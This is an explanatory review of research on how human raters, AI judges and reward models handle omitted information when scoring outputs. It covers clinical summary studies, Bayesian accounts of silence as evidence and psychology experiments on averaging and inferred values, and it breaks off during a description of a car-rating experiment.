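# How human and AI evaluators treat missing information when they score outputs

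## What counts as missing information, and how should a fair evaluator treat it?

An evaluator is a person or model that scores a piece of writing, grades it, or compares it with another piece and picks the better one. Teachers, referees and paid raters do this work, and language models now do much of it too. AI developers use the scores to compare models and to train new ones. Every answer, report, proof or summary leaves something out, and an evaluator may miss the gap, fill it with a guess, or deduct marks for it. Psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists have each studied part of this process.

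In an invented summary of research on a school reading programme, the author reports that pupils in two trials gained 8 points on a reading test, and that a third, larger trial found no gain. The author explains that pupils normally gain 2 points a month, so 8 points equals four months of progress. Every trial lasted one term, so nobody knows whether the gain persists. The author still thinks schools should try the programme. An editor then shortens the summary to two points: pupils in two trials gained four months of reading progress, and schools should try the programme. The shortened version contains nothing false, but it omits a contrary finding (the third trial), a caveat (the trials lasted only a term) and a reasoning step (the conversion from points to months).

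Each cut is an omission, which is relevant content that the output leaves out. If the editor had written that all three trials succeeded, that would be a commission, which is content that is false, altered or added without support. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, make the same distinction for AI scribes, software that drafts a doctor's note from a recorded consultation. An omission there is something the consultation established but the note leaves out.

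Omissions are harder for an evaluator to find than false claims because, as *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) points out, an omitted fact leaves no text to inspect. Every sentence in a summary can be supported by the source while the summary still leaves out a condition or quantity on which the source's meaning depends. Omissions are also common. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 147 AI-written summaries of patient charts in which clinicians flagged 46 omissions and only 5 hallucinations (statements that the record does not support). The gap was smaller in another review it cites, of emergency department summaries by GPT-4, where 47% contained omissions and 42% contained hallucinations.

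### When leaving something out is fine

Every summary leaves something out, so an evaluator needs a way to tell a harmful gap from ordinary brevity. Lin and colleagues count a sentence in the patient's record as an omission only if it is salient, meaning that it belongs in the summary, and the summary does not cover it. They estimate salience as the probability that a clinician would have included the sentence, using a model trained on summaries that clinicians wrote. Across 5,000 hospital admissions and 2.9 million sentences, 63.5% of the sentences supported nothing in the clinician's own summary, so by this standard most of the record can be left out without counting as an omission.

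But clinicians also forget things, so a standard based on their habits will have some of the same gaps. Fox and colleagues checked 98 clinician-written notes against transcripts of the consultations and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. In the larger of their two collections, missing facts made up 56% of the discrepancies.

The opposite policy, which counts every gap as a fault, does worse. *Focus On Facts* (2026) describes a model trained to rate two texts as similar only when one contains nearly all the facts in the other. On 1,600 news summaries, the model's ratings of similarity between article and summary correlated weakly (0.21) with experts' ratings of factual consistency before this training, and almost not at all (0.02) afterwards. This is probably because the trained model marks down even faithful summaries for leaving out facts.

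A fair evaluator has to decide what matters, and evaluators do not agree on that by default. Fox and colleagues had two frontier language models grade the importance of the same clinical details, and the models agreed barely more often than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). With a written rubric, a list of criteria to score against, kappa reached 0.66. The rubric result came from a different pair of models and a different set of details, so the rubric may not account for all of the improvement.

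The stakes of missing information matter as well as its relevance. Gringras (2026) objects that existing benchmarks treat a refusal to tell a joke like a refusal to triage a patient. His *IatroBench*, a set of 60 clinical scenarios for testing language models, scores omission harm from 0 to 4 and commission harm separately from 0 to 3, then weights omissions by how urgent the situation is. A single quality score could hide that a harmless response was also useless.

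### Who evaluates, and with what in front of them

The evaluator may be a human rater, an AI judge, or a reward model. An AI judge is a language model prompted to score or compare outputs. A reward model is trained on preferences to give each output a number, which developers use to train a model or select among outputs. A human or an AI judge can be told to look for gaps. A reward model usually just returns its number, and any tendency to penalize or overlook gaps comes from the preferences in its training data.

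What the evaluator can compare the output with probably matters as much. An evaluator who sees the long and short versions of the reading summary side by side can easily notice that the short one omits the third trial, but nothing in the short version alone reveals the omission. Researchers often use side-by-side comparisons to test whether a judge can detect a gap at all. They report paired discrimination, which is how often the judge scores a flawed text below the intact version, with ties counted as half, so that 0.5 is chance. Outside the laboratory, evaluators rarely have an intact version for comparison.

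A source document helps an evaluator find missing information if the evaluator reads it to look for what the output omits. A reference answer helps too, but Lin and colleagues observe that a hospital asking a model for a summary has no reference summary to compare it with. Even loose comparisons affect what people notice. In the experiment reported in *Making Absence Visible* (2026), participants found more categories missing from charts of data on energy, wealth and political regimes when they had a few concrete examples for comparison than when they had one overall baseline. Detection also rose sharply when the researchers prompted them to look for what was missing.

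A rubric can help an evaluator notice missing information or cause the evaluator to overlook it. Gringras had two AI judges score the same responses under different instructions. The judge following a detailed physician-written protocol found some omission harm in 551 cases, and the judge with a simpler rubric found none in 477 of them. Two physicians who applied the simpler rubric by hand agreed with the second judge about as well as they agreed with each other, which suggests that the judge applied the rubric properly. Gringras traces the fault to a question in that rubric that caps the omission score at 1 out of 4 whenever a refusal directs the user to usable help, so a better judge with the same rubric would make the same mistake.

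### Four ways to treat a gap

Suppose the evaluator does notice that information is missing. Say a report is marked out of 10 on four items, and its overall score is the plain average. Three items earn 9, 8 and 7. The fourth, the treatment of contrary evidence, is missing.

| Treatment | Mark entered for the missing item | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | none; average the other three | 8.0 |
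| Treat it as neutral | 5, the middle of the scale | 7.25 |
| Infer a value | 3, if reports that skip this item tend to be weak on it | 6.75 |
| Penalise it | 0 | 6.0 |

These choices give authors different incentives. If the evaluator ignores gaps, an author gains by leaving out any item that would score below 8. If gaps count as neutral, that threshold drops to 5. A flat penalty removes this incentive, but it also penalizes an author who looked for contrary evidence, found none and didn't think to say so.

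Inferring a value is the only one of the four that depends on why the item is missing, and the inference can be favourable. When a strong chess player annotates a game and skips an obvious recapture, readers assume that the player saw it. Such inferences are difficult because the evaluator has to know something about who leaves what out, and when.

### What silence is worth

A gap can cost an output marks for two quite different reasons. The reader may lose something: a head teacher who never hears of the third trial may waste the school's money, whatever the editor's motives were. An evaluator who has the trials on the desk can see that loss directly and has nothing to infer. The other reason concerns what the evaluator cannot see. If a report never mentions that the analysts checked their data for errors, did they skip the check, or did they do it and not write it up? Here the silence itself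 has to serve as evidence, and Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives its exact weight. In the odds form that Young, Madsen and Yousefi (2023), in *The Epistemic Weight of Silence*, use, applied to reports:

odds of sound to unsound, given silence = prior odds × (share of sound reports that are silent ÷ share of unsound reports that are silent)

Missing information is evidence about whether an output is sound only if sound and unsound outputs omit it at different rates. Suppose that half of 100 reports are sound, and that 80% of the sound reports and 20% of the unsound ones mention a particular check. Then 10 sound reports and 40 unsound ones omit it, so the probability that a report is sound falls from 0.5 to 0.2 if it omits the check. If 80% of both groups mention the check, 10 reports in each group omit it, and the probability stays at 0.5.

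The prior matters too. If nine in ten of this team's reports are sound, then under the first set of rates the omission lowers the odds that this one is sound from 9:1 to 9:4, a probability of about 0.69. A trusted author's report can therefore have the same omission and still be more likely sound than not.

Omitting a check is often weaker evidence than mentioning it. Suppose 30% of sound reports and 5% of unsound ones mention an unusual check. At even prior odds, a mention raises the probability that a report is sound to 0.86, while an omission lowers it only to 0.42. Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005) derive the general condition in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*. Applied to this case, and provided that sound reports mention the check more often than unsound ones, a mention is the stronger evidence at even odds whenever the share of unsound reports that omit the check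 (95%) exceeds the share of sound reports that mention it (30%). They note that many clinical and psychological tests meet the equivalent condition. An evaluator may therefore be right to give large credit for an unusual check and deduct only a little for its absence.

Deducting nothing for silence, however, is inconsistent. If mention makes soundness more likely, then by the rules of probability silence must make it less likely. Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, uses this to argue against the motto that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. A lack of bear tracks in the snow around a cabin is some evidence that no bear came by, provided one has actually looked and takes account of everything else one knows. If a friend at the cabin likes to cover up bear tracks, clean snow is not evidence either way. Similarly, if a strict word limit forces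 good and bad authors alike to drop caveats, the absence of caveats does not help an evaluator tell them apart.

### From ghosts to reference letters

This standard grew out of a debate about whether the argument from ignorance is a fallacy. Logic textbooks since John Locke have warned against this argument, with examples such as "ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't". But scientists often reason from missing evidence, and "this drug is safe, because no one has found any side effects" has much the same form and can be sensible. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, proposed that the textbook examples are legitimate in form but weak. According to Hahn and colleagues, the ghost argument is so weak because people doubt that any test would detect a ghost and already thought ghosts unlikely.

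The same paper discusses epistemic closure, the degree to which a source is complete. Railway timetables list every stop, so if Hatfield isn't listed, the train doesn't stop there. If Smith "hasn't said that he's not coming" to a staff picnic, that is good evidence that he will come if all his colleagues have replied, but no evidence if none have. Hahn and colleagues gave 72 students arguments based on a timetable, a library catalogue, hospital notes and a newspaper archive. The students found arguments from missing statements less convincing than arguments from direct positive ones, but how much less depended on the source. A blank in a completed checklist therefore deserves more weight from an evaluator than the same blank in a three-line summary.

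People also seem to respond to how surprising an absence is. Hsu, Horng and colleagues (2017), in *When Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*, varied how much people should expect an event to be missing, and asked them whether its absence was a coincidence or a real pattern. Judgments in two experiments fitted a simple Bayesian model in which less probable absences stand out more. These experiments tested how people weigh absences, but noticing them can be a separate problem. Describing related research in *When something is missing*, Hsu (2017) imagines a rule that all pub-goers drink both dark and light beer, and asks how easily anyone would spot the one customer who only ever orders light.

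In this literature, the closest match to scoring an output is an experiment on reference letters. "James is always punctual and polite" is praise, but it does James no good in a letter supporting his application to study mathematics. The philosopher Paul Grice explained that people are expected to be as informative as the occasion requires, so readers infer that a maths teacher who writes only about punctuality is avoiding the subject of maths. In *Damned by Faint Praise*, Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009) turned this into a Bayesian prediction that faint praise should hurt a candidate when the referee would be more likely to stay silent about poor ability than about good ability.

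In one experiment, 95 students rated from 0 to 100 whether James should get a university place in mathematics, then rated him again after reading a reference. Ratings fell when his maths teacher wrote only that he was punctual and tried to look smart, but rose when the same remark followed strong praise of his mathematics. The remark had no reliable effect when it came from a tutor who met James once a term. The first two results are the reverse of what an averaging rule predicts. Under that rule, each new item pulls the rating toward its own value, so a weak item should lower a high opinion more than a middling one.

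The ratings fit Bayes' theorem moderately well. Harris and colleagues also asked the students how likely the referee would be to mention or pass over James's ability, and the ratings predicted from those answers correlated with the actual ones at 0.43. Only 4 of the 62 students who had read faint praise alone gave answers implying that silence should not count against James. None of the four showed the effect, but four people are too few for a good test. McKenzie, Lee and Chen had explained similar findings by proposing that readers hold an advocate's case to a minimum standard and turn against it when it falls short. Harris and colleagues prefer their own account because it needs no such standard, but the experiment does not really decide between the two.

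Young and colleagues explain silence rates by proposing that a source may stay silent because it wants its audience to believe something but doesn't want to lie. They had 325 people read dialogues in which a politician ignored a question about whether a tax reform had worked. Readers took the silence as a bad sign for the reform when the question invited good news. They took it more seriously from the finance minister than from a junior member, and more seriously in a parliament where lying was illegal than in the street. A model using other people's prior beliefs accounted for 98% of the variation across the eight average ratings, though averaging hides differences between individual judgments.

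The comparison between parliament and street matters for anyone who grades outputs. When authors want a high score but won't state a falsehood, an evaluator can infer weaknesses from what they leave out, which economists study as strategic disclosure. Looking closely for omissions doesn't help against authors who are willing to invent a check they never ran, because they leave no such gap.

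## How do people turn incomplete information into a single rating?

Bayes' theorem gives the weight that missing information should carry, but a grader still has to combine everything in a report into one score. Psychologists have studied how people combine information since the 1960s, mostly by asking them to rate invented people. For example, a student reads that someone is sincere and clumsy, then marks on a scale how much they would like that person. This task is very different from grading a report, but the experimenter controls exactly which items a rater sees, and so can remove one and measure the effect on the rating.

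The American psychologist Norman Anderson developed the best-known account of how people form such ratings, information integration theory. It divides the process into three steps: valuation, integration and response. In valuation, the rater gives each piece of information a value (how good or bad it is for the judgment) and a weight (how much it matters). For example, punctuality is a good quality, but it carries little weight in judging a mathematician. In integration, the rater combines the values and weights into one private impression, using a simple algebraic rule. In response, the rater turns that impression into a mark on the experimenter's scale.

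Researchers see only the final mark. If two graders disagree, one of them may value an item lower, give it more weight, or never award more than 7. Anderson varied the items independently of one another and worked backwards from the pattern of ratings, because different rules for combining items produce different patterns.

### Adding or averaging

Most of the argument has been about two candidate rules. Under the adding rule,

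R = s₀ + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

and under the averaging rule,

R = (w₀s₀ + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) ÷ (w₀ + w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

R is the rating, n is the number of items the rater sees, and sᵢ and wᵢ are the value and weight of item i. The initial impression, s₀, is the rating the rater would give before seeing any items, and w₀ is its weight. In the adding rule, item values are measured from the neutral point of the scale, so a bad item has a negative value.

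An item contributes the same amount under the adding rule, whatever else the rater knows. Under the averaging rule, it counts in proportion to its share of the total weight, so a new item reduces the shares of the other items and of the initial impression.

Neither formula has a term for a missing item, but a missing item still affects the rating. The report that didn't discuss contrary evidence earned 9, 8 and 7 on three other items. With an initial impression of 5 and equal weights, the averaging rule gives (5 + 9 + 8 + 7) ÷ 4 = 7.25. The evaluator could reach this number without noticing the gap, and would also reach it by deliberately scoring the gap as neutral. The initial impression counts for more because fewer items are averaged with it.

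### The set-size effect

Suppose a rater using a scale from 0 to 10 averages an initial impression of 5 with items that are each worth 8, giving them all equal weight. One item produces a rating of (5 + 8) ÷ 2 = 6.5, two produce 7, and four produce (5 + 32) ÷ 5 = 7.4. More items would bring the rating closer to 8, but it would never reach 8. This tendency for ratings to grow more extreme as the rater sees more items of the same value is called the set-size effect.

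The effect first looked like evidence for adding, because the plain average of any number of 8s is 8. But averaging can also explain it if the average includes an initial impression, as Anderson proposed. The two rules still predict different step sizes. If one item raises the rating from 5 to 6.5, adding predicts that four such items will raise it to 11, which is off the scale, whereas averaging predicts that each new item will raise it by less than the one before.

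Kaplan (1970), in *Forming impressions of personality*, tested whether the initial impression behaves as the formula requires. He asked 600 male students to spend seven minutes listing words that could describe other people's behaviour. He then picked 18 students whose early words were mostly positive and 18 whose early words were mostly negative, assuming that the words revealed how each group would view a stranger. All 36 rated imaginary people described by one to six adjectives, either all highly favourable or all highly unfavourable. The table gives their average ratings, on a scale from 0 (dislike very much) to 70 (like very much).

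| Adjectives shown | Favourable, positive group | Favourable, negative group | Unfavourable, positive group | Unfavourable, negative group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.6 | 54.0 | 18.1 | 16.4 |
| 2 | 61.2 | 56.2 | 12.9 | 12.6 |
| 3 | 62.6 | 59.4 | 11.6 | 10.1 |
| 4 | 64.6 | 60.5 | 7.9 | 7.3 |
| 6 | 66.7 | 62.4 | 7.2 | 6.3 |

The set-size effect appears in every column, and later adjectives mostly move the ratings less than early ones. Averaging predicts this pattern, but it could also arise because ratings near the end of a scale have little room left to move. The positive group gave higher ratings overall, as Kaplan expected.

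The difference between the groups didn't fade as adjectives were added, although it should have. For favourable adjectives it was just under 5 points with one adjective and 4.3 with six. Kaplan suspected redundancy, because six favourable adjectives that imply one another carry less than six adjectives' worth of information. But redundancy should also have kept the ratings from rising so close to the top of the scale. The two groups together averaged about 14 points short of the top with one favourable adjective and about 5 points short with six. In the averaging formula, this distance and the difference between the groups both depend on the initial impression's share of the weight. So if the distance fell by 60%, the difference should have fallen by at least as much, to below 2 points. It seems more likely that some of Kaplan's students were lenient raters, and that kind of leniency doesn't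 fade as raters get more information. The estimate is rough because each group had only 18 people.

Whether the set-size effect appears also depends on how researchers test for it. The effect was highly reliable when each person rated sets of several sizes, but often absent when each person saw only one size. *The set-size effect in personality impression formation is not an artifact* (1974) discusses the dispute that this discrepancy started. The discrepancy makes sense if raters need something to compare a short description with. *Overestimating the Importance of the Given Information in Multiattribute Consumer Judgment*, by Sanbonmatsu, Kardes and colleagues, likewise describes consumer judgments as often insensitive to set size, which is one sign of omission neglect, the failure to notice or adjust for missing information.

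The effect is clear when people compare options side by side. In *Person preference choices* (1971), 35 undergraduates saw pairs of people described by different numbers of equally valued adjectives, and said which person they would rather have as a friend and by how much. They tended to prefer the person with more adjectives when the adjectives were positive, and the person with fewer when they were negative.

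Under the averaging formula, doubling a set from four items to eight should raise the rating from 7.4 to about 7.7, whether every item is an 8 or half are 7s and half are 9s. In *Set-size effect in impression formation as a function of set homogeneity-heterogeneity*, Singh had 30 people rate sixteen imaginary people described by four or eight traits, and found the predicted effect only when the traits in a set were alike. This makes the formula harder to apply to graders, because most of what they grade mixes strong parts with merely adequate ones.

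### What a mildly good item does

Both rules predict a set-size effect, but they can predict opposite changes when a rater learns of a mildly good item. Suppose a rater has seen one item worth 8, which gives a rating of 6.5 under either rule, and then learns of another worth 6. Under the adding rule, the rating rises because the new item is above neutral. Under the averaging rule, it falls to 6.3 because the new item is worth less than the current rating. Anderson reported in 1965 that people described by two very favourable adjectives became less likeable when two mildly favourable ones were added, as the averaging rule predicts.

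The full test also includes a weak item. For example, a grader might mark reports on their methods, which are poor (2) or strong (8), and on their data, which are middling (6) or not described. In this example, the adding rule gives each item a weight of one half.

| Rule | Data | Rating with poor methods | Rating with strong methods | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | shown, worth 6 | 4.3 | 6.3 | 2.0 |
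| Averaging | not described | 3.5 | 6.5 | 3.0 |
| Adding | shown, worth 6 | 4.0 | 7.0 | 3.0 |
| Adding | not described | 3.5 | 6.5 | 3.0 |

If graders average, describing the middling data raises the poor report's score and lowers the strong report's, so the plotted lines for ratings with and without the data cross. If graders add, the same description raises both scores by half a point, and the lines stay parallel. An author with strong methods can therefore gain by not describing mediocre data, but only if the grader averages.

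Both rules predict parallel lines when a rater always sees both items, so trials with complete information cannot distinguish between them. Birnbaum (1974) drew the same distinction. In an early experiment by Anderson, most of the 12 people's ratings roughly fit parallel lines, and the tests that varied the number of items provided the evidence that favoured averaging.

Ratings don't always form the parallel lines that averaging with constant weights predicts. In *Morality Judgments* (Birnbaum, 1972), 100 students rated how immoral 25 pairs of misdeeds were, such as pocketing a tip meant for a waitress and poisoning a neighbour's dog. Other students had rated each misdeed alone. An averaging rule with constant weights predicted the pair ratings very well, with a correlation of 0.94, but for 85 of the 100 students the lines spread apart. The rating of a pair was closer to that of the worse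 misdeed than an average would put it, so adding a mild offence to a serious one hardly lowered the rating. A second experiment, with 38 students, 64 pairs and different scale labels, gave the same pattern.

Birnbaum suggested that people have a more precise idea of how bad a serious misdeed is, and that they judge a pair of items near the one they are surer about. Alternatively, bad items may simply carry more weight. An averaging rule could then still hold, but it would need a separate weight estimated for every item, which would make it much harder to refute. Extra weight on bad items would also increase the benefit of omitting them. If the initial impression is 5 and is included in the average, items worth 8 and 2 give a rating of 5.0 under equal weights, but about 4.3 if the bad item counts double. Leaving out the bad item gives 6.5 either way, so the author gains more from the omission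 when the bad item counts double.

### Guessing the missing value

In *Adding versus Averaging Models Revisited*, Yamagishi and Hill (1981) challenged the crossover test's assumption that raters stop considering an item when the experimenter removes it. A grader who reads about strong methods may well suppose that the data are good too. The methods then affect the rating both directly and through what the grader infers about the data. Yamagishi and Hill called their version a path-analytic model, after the statistical technique for separating direct from indirect effects.

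Suppose the grader above adds, and guesses that the undescribed data are worth 3 when the methods are poor and 7 when the methods are strong. The ratings become 2.5 and 7.5, compared with 4.0 and 7.0 when the data are shown to be middling. The lines cross even though the grader adds rather than averages, so the crossover rules out only an adding rule in which raters ignore the missing item.

Researchers can test the accounts against each other by using two attributes where people expect a good value on one to mean a poor value on the other, such as price and quality. A shopper likes a low price but may take it as a sign of poor quality. If the shopper rates a low price 8 and a high price 2, and guesses a quality of 3 for cheap goods and 7 for expensive ones, the adding rule with half the weight on each attribute gives 5.5 for the cheap product and 4.5 for the expensive one. The low price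 raises the rating by only 1 point, compared with 3 when the quality is known. Averaging without guesses predicts that price will matter more when the quality is unknown, because price is then the only information the shopper has.

Levin, Johnson and Faraone (1984), in *Information integration in price-quality tradeoffs*, ran this kind of test with ground beef. People rated how satisfied they expected to be with a purchase, given its price, its quality or both. Some responded as if a high price meant high quality and a low price meant low quality whenever the quality was missing. Others seemed to fill the gap with a constant value regardless of price. A rule in which missing items simply drop out fits neither group well, so Levin and colleagues proposed an averaging model that includes inferred values along with the ones shown. For two items, with the second missing, it can be written as

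R = (w₀s₀ + w₁s₁ + w₂ŝ₂) ÷ (w₀ + w₁ + w₂)

where ŝ₂ is the inferred value, the value the rater assigns to the item that isn't there. If ŝ₂ is a constant, the item that is shown keeps the same influence it had when the information was complete. If ŝ₂ depends on the shown item, that influence grows or shrinks according to how the rater thinks the two go together, and by more for raters who care more about the missing item. The ordinary averaging rule returns if the missing item's weight falls to zero. This is a sensible model, and it is also a very accommodating one. Unless researchers find out separately what people assume, it can fit almost any pattern of ratings.

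Johnson and Levin then moved from two attributes to several in *More than Meets the Eye* (1985). People evaluated televisions described by varying amounts of information, and the more information was missing, the less favourable the evaluation. Averaging around a neutral initial impression predicts that missing information moves ratings of both good and bad televisions towards the middle, so it doesn't explain a general fall. Either people disliked the gaps themselves, or they guessed that the missing attributes were poor.

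Shoppers could also rate sparsely described televisions lower without guessing low about the missing attributes. They may start with a poor impression of any television they know little about, and averaging that impression with the listed attributes would lower the rating without any guess about the missing ones. They may also guess fairly and then lower the guess because they are unsure of it, a mechanism the marketing researcher Robert Meyer proposed in 1981. Or they may deduct something because information is missing.

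Two other experiments count against a fixed deduction. In Levin's *How changes in price and salary affect economic satisfaction*, people rated how satisfied they would be with combinations of pay raises and price increases. Ratings were low when the raise was left out, but high when the price increase was left out. A fixed deduction would have lowered both. The natural explanation is that people assumed the missing raise was small or the missing price increase was close to zero. But averaging can produce the same pattern without any assumption about the missing half, since good news counts for more when there is no bad news to average it with.

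The wording of the available facts also affects how people rate options with missing information. Levin, Johnson and colleagues (1985), in *Framing effects in judgment tasks with varying amounts of information*, presented equivalent facts in positive or negative terms, much as an exam result can be reported as the share of answers right or the share wrong. Options with both attributes described were rated higher under the positive wording. Options missing the key attribute compared less favorably with these fully described options under the positive wording than under the negative. A fixed deduction for each gap would not produce this difference. It would arise if people filled the gap with about the same value in both versions, because under the positive wording that value replaces a better-sounding fact.

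### Lower ratings without a guess

In all of these experiments, researchers inferred people's assumptions from their ratings. The accounts' predictions differ more sharply for cases where the description stays the same and the rater only becomes aware that something is missing from it.

| Account | Influence of a shown item when another is missing | Overall level of the rating | Same description, but the rater now notices the gap |
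|---|---|---|---|
| Adding, gap ignored | unchanged | loses whatever the missing item would have contributed | no change |
| Averaging, gap ignored | greater | moves towards the initial impression | no change |
| Inferred value | greater or smaller, depending on how the rater links the two | depends on the guess | changes if noticing prompts a guess |
| Fixed deduction | unchanged | lower | lower |

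Simmons and Lynch (1991), in *Inference Effects without Inference Making?*, ran the experiment in the last column. People evaluated products described by a single attribute and also saw descriptions of competing brands. Simmons and Lynch varied which attributes the competitors' descriptions covered. This changed which attributes seemed to be missing from the products of interest, even though those products' descriptions stayed the same. Similarly, someone who reads that a television has a sharp picture is more likely to notice that no guarantee is mentioned if a rival is described as having a sharp picture and a five-year guarantee.

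The manipulation made people think more about the undescribed attributes, lowered their ratings of a target set of products, and made the described attribute matter less. Neither of the rules that ignore missing information can explain these effects, because the manipulation changed nothing in their formulas. A fixed deduction can explain the lower ratings, but not why the described attribute mattered less.

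Earlier researchers had treated effects like these as signs that people were inferring missing values. Simmons and Lynch recorded people's thoughts during their evaluations and found that those who noted a missing attribute usually did not infer its value. Their analysis indicated that inference did not cause either effect.

A noticed gap may lower ratings and weaken the effect of the described attribute without any guess about the missing value, if it enters the average as a separate item with a poor value and its own weight. Suppose, for illustration, that a product has one described attribute, worth 8 or 2, which is averaged equally with an initial impression of 5. The ratings are 6.5 and 3.5. If a noticed gap worth 3 is added with the same weight as each of the other two items, the ratings fall to about 5.3 and 3.3, and the difference made by the described attribute shrinks from 3 points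 to 2. Filling the gap with a constant guess of 3 gives the same results, which is why the dispute has been so hard to settle. A shopper who thinks "the guarantee is probably poor" and one who thinks "I don't like not being told about the guarantee" can give identical ratings, and collecting more ratings will not tell them apart.

The argument therefore depends mostly on the evidence about people's thoughts. That evidence is incomplete, because people don't report everything they think, and a quick assumption may not appear in a record of their thoughts. Still, the result means that anyone who claims people infer missing information needs more evidence than a fall in ratings on its own.

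How people handle missing information probably also depends on whether they rate one option or compare several. When comparing, they can rely more on the information the options share, which the formulas for a single rating leave out. Paul Slovic and Douglas MacPhillamy showed in 1974 that people comparing two candidates give extra weight to a dimension on which they have information about both. A grader comparing two reports may likewise give more weight to what both cover and less to the rest.

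### Different raters, different rules

The averages in these experiments also hide a lot of disagreement. A low price might add 3 points to shoppers' ratings when they know a product's quality. When quality is missing, half the shoppers in a panel might infer it from price, so a low price adds only 1 point for them. The other half might fill in a constant, so a low price still adds 3. A researcher who looked only at the panel's average of 2 points would conclude that price loses a third of its influence when quality is missing, although it loses two-thirds for half the panel and none for the rest.

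Ebenbach and Moore (2000), in *Incomplete information, inferences, and individual differences*, examined people individually in two studies, with 74 and 76 participants. They described scenarios about reintroducing an endangered species and siting a waste processing facility. They varied the relevant facts independently, left some out, and asked participants what they had assumed about the missing ones. Only about 15% of participants gave judgments consistent with the inferred-value model.

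That is a poor result for a model meant to replace averaging, but it doesn't show that averaging explains the other 85%. Ebenbach and Moore concluded that people may handle missing information differently at different times, or may not generally follow either model in judgments of this kind. Participants differed in what they assumed and how readily they filled gaps, and individual participants were inconsistent from one gap to the next.

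Incomplete scenarios got less favourable judgments, the same penalty that Johnson and Levin found with televisions. Here, though, the size of the penalty was related to what participants said they had assumed. This seems to conflict with Simmons and Lynch, whose shoppers mostly noticed that information was missing without inferring what it was. The methods may explain some of the conflict. Asking people what they assumed can prompt them to report assumptions they never used, while a record of their passing thoughts will miss assumptions they don't put into words. The topics also differ. People have more reason to wonder about the safety of a waste facility than about the guarantee on a television when that information is missing.

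*Incomplete Information Consumer Choice* reports that missing information has less influence on the choices of people with a high need for cognition, a personality measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. It also reports that choosing between incompletely described options can affect what people later prefer and buy, so missing information may continue to influence people after the initial judgment.

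People also infer missing information more systematically when they know what it is likely to be. Jekel, Glöckner and colleagues (2014), in *Approximating rationality under incomplete information*, studied choices between two options when a clue was available for one and missing for the other. Suppose one report passed an outside audit and the other doesn't mention an audit. If audits usually separate reports, with one of a pair passing and the other failing, then the report that doesn't mention one probably failed. If nearly every report passes, it probably passed too. The three experiments found that people were sensitive to how often a clue separated the options and used this to fill in what was missing. Participants could learn how often from instructions or experience. A grader with a stack of unfamiliar reports usually lacks this information, and may guess at one gap, mark down another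 and ignore a third without realizing that all three should be treated the same way.

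## When do people notice a gap, and when do they hold it against the subject?

Johnson and Levin's shoppers rated televisions lower the more the descriptions left out. But in a 1992 experiment, David Sanbonmatsu, Frank Kardes and Paul Herr gave people either a short or a long list of a camera's good features, and those with little or moderate knowledge of cameras rated it about equally well whichever list they read. They also felt about equally sure, even though the raters considered the missing features important.

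Both results make sense if marking something down for a gap takes two steps. The rater has to notice that information is missing, and then treat its absence as a bad sign, or at least as a reason for caution. In a later paper, Sanbonmatsu and colleagues say of the camera experiment that ratings of the briefly described camera became more moderate only when people realized that important facts were absent. So most of the camera raters seem not to have noticed the gap. The television shoppers read descriptions that varied in how much information they gave, which probably helped them notice when some was missing.

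### The description sets the criteria

In 2003 Sanbonmatsu and colleagues proposed that people overlook the absence of a fact they consider important because most of them don't have a list in mind of what matters in a camera or a bicycle. When they judge one, they take their criteria from the description in front of them. If it covers weight and warranty, those come to mind as the things that make a bicycle good, and the description seems nearly complete. In terms of the averaging rule, the items shown get too much weight, which leaves little for the initial impression that would have pulled the rating towards the middle.

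This would explain why readers of James's reference letter did notice that it left out mathematics. Mathematical ability is an obvious criterion for an application to study mathematics, so readers didn't need the letter to bring it up. Sanbonmatsu and colleagues expect people to notice a missing price too, because most people look for a product's price whether or not the seller mentions it.

Their first experiment tested whether a description changes what people think is important. They had 171 students read four comments about a touring bicycle, supposedly by enthusiasts who had ridden it. Some students read about its cornering, comfort, frame strength and styling. Others read about its gears and brakes, warranty, weight and ride. After 90 seconds the experimenters took the comments away and asked students to name the four to eight features that matter most in judging a bicycle. On average,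 students named 2.25 of the four features they had read about and 1.23 of the four they hadn't. Each set of features was shown to some students and not to others, so the difference can't arise just because one set mattered more. Whether the comments were flattering or critical made no reliable difference overall.

The students also took an eight-question test of bicycle knowledge, and the results differed by score.

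| Knowledge of bicycles | Students | Features named from the description they read | Features named from the other description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 91 | 2.31 | 1.00 |
| Moderate | 62 | 2.18 | 1.42 |
| High | 18 | 2.22 | 1.78 |

The experts named about as many features from the description as everyone else, but they also thought of more absent features, as one would expect if they already had their own list in mind. Experts in the camera experiment were also less likely to give extreme ratings based on a few facts. The difference between 2.22 and 1.78 was not statistically reliable, but 18 people are too few to show that experts are free of the bias.

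The novices may have been behaving reasonably. Listeners usually assume that a speaker mentions what matters most, so a student who knows nothing about bicycles could reasonably conclude that four enthusiasts had picked the important features. Sanbonmatsu and colleagues reply that experts would follow the same conversational rule, yet the experts didn't show the effect. This reply is not very convincing, because someone who already knows what matters has less reason to take hints from a speaker. The researchers also point out that the instructions asked for up to eight features, which implied that the four shown weren't the only ones that mattered. If the charitable explanation is right, borrowing criteria from a description is sensible when its author wants to inform, but risky when the author wants a high score.

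People may also name a feature only because they have just read about it and it is fresh in memory. Sanbonmatsu and colleagues concede that the result is not very surprising at this level. The result matters for scoring only if the features people think of also affect their ratings.

### Seeing a rival

In their second experiment, which also measured ratings, 83 students read a transcript from a fictional radio programme sponsored by a car dealer. All of them read about car A, which cost under $12,000 and had three good features. Thirty-seven of them also read about car B, which was in the same price range and had six good features that the description of car A didn't mention. The students then listed the features that matter most in a car and rated car A from −4 to +4.

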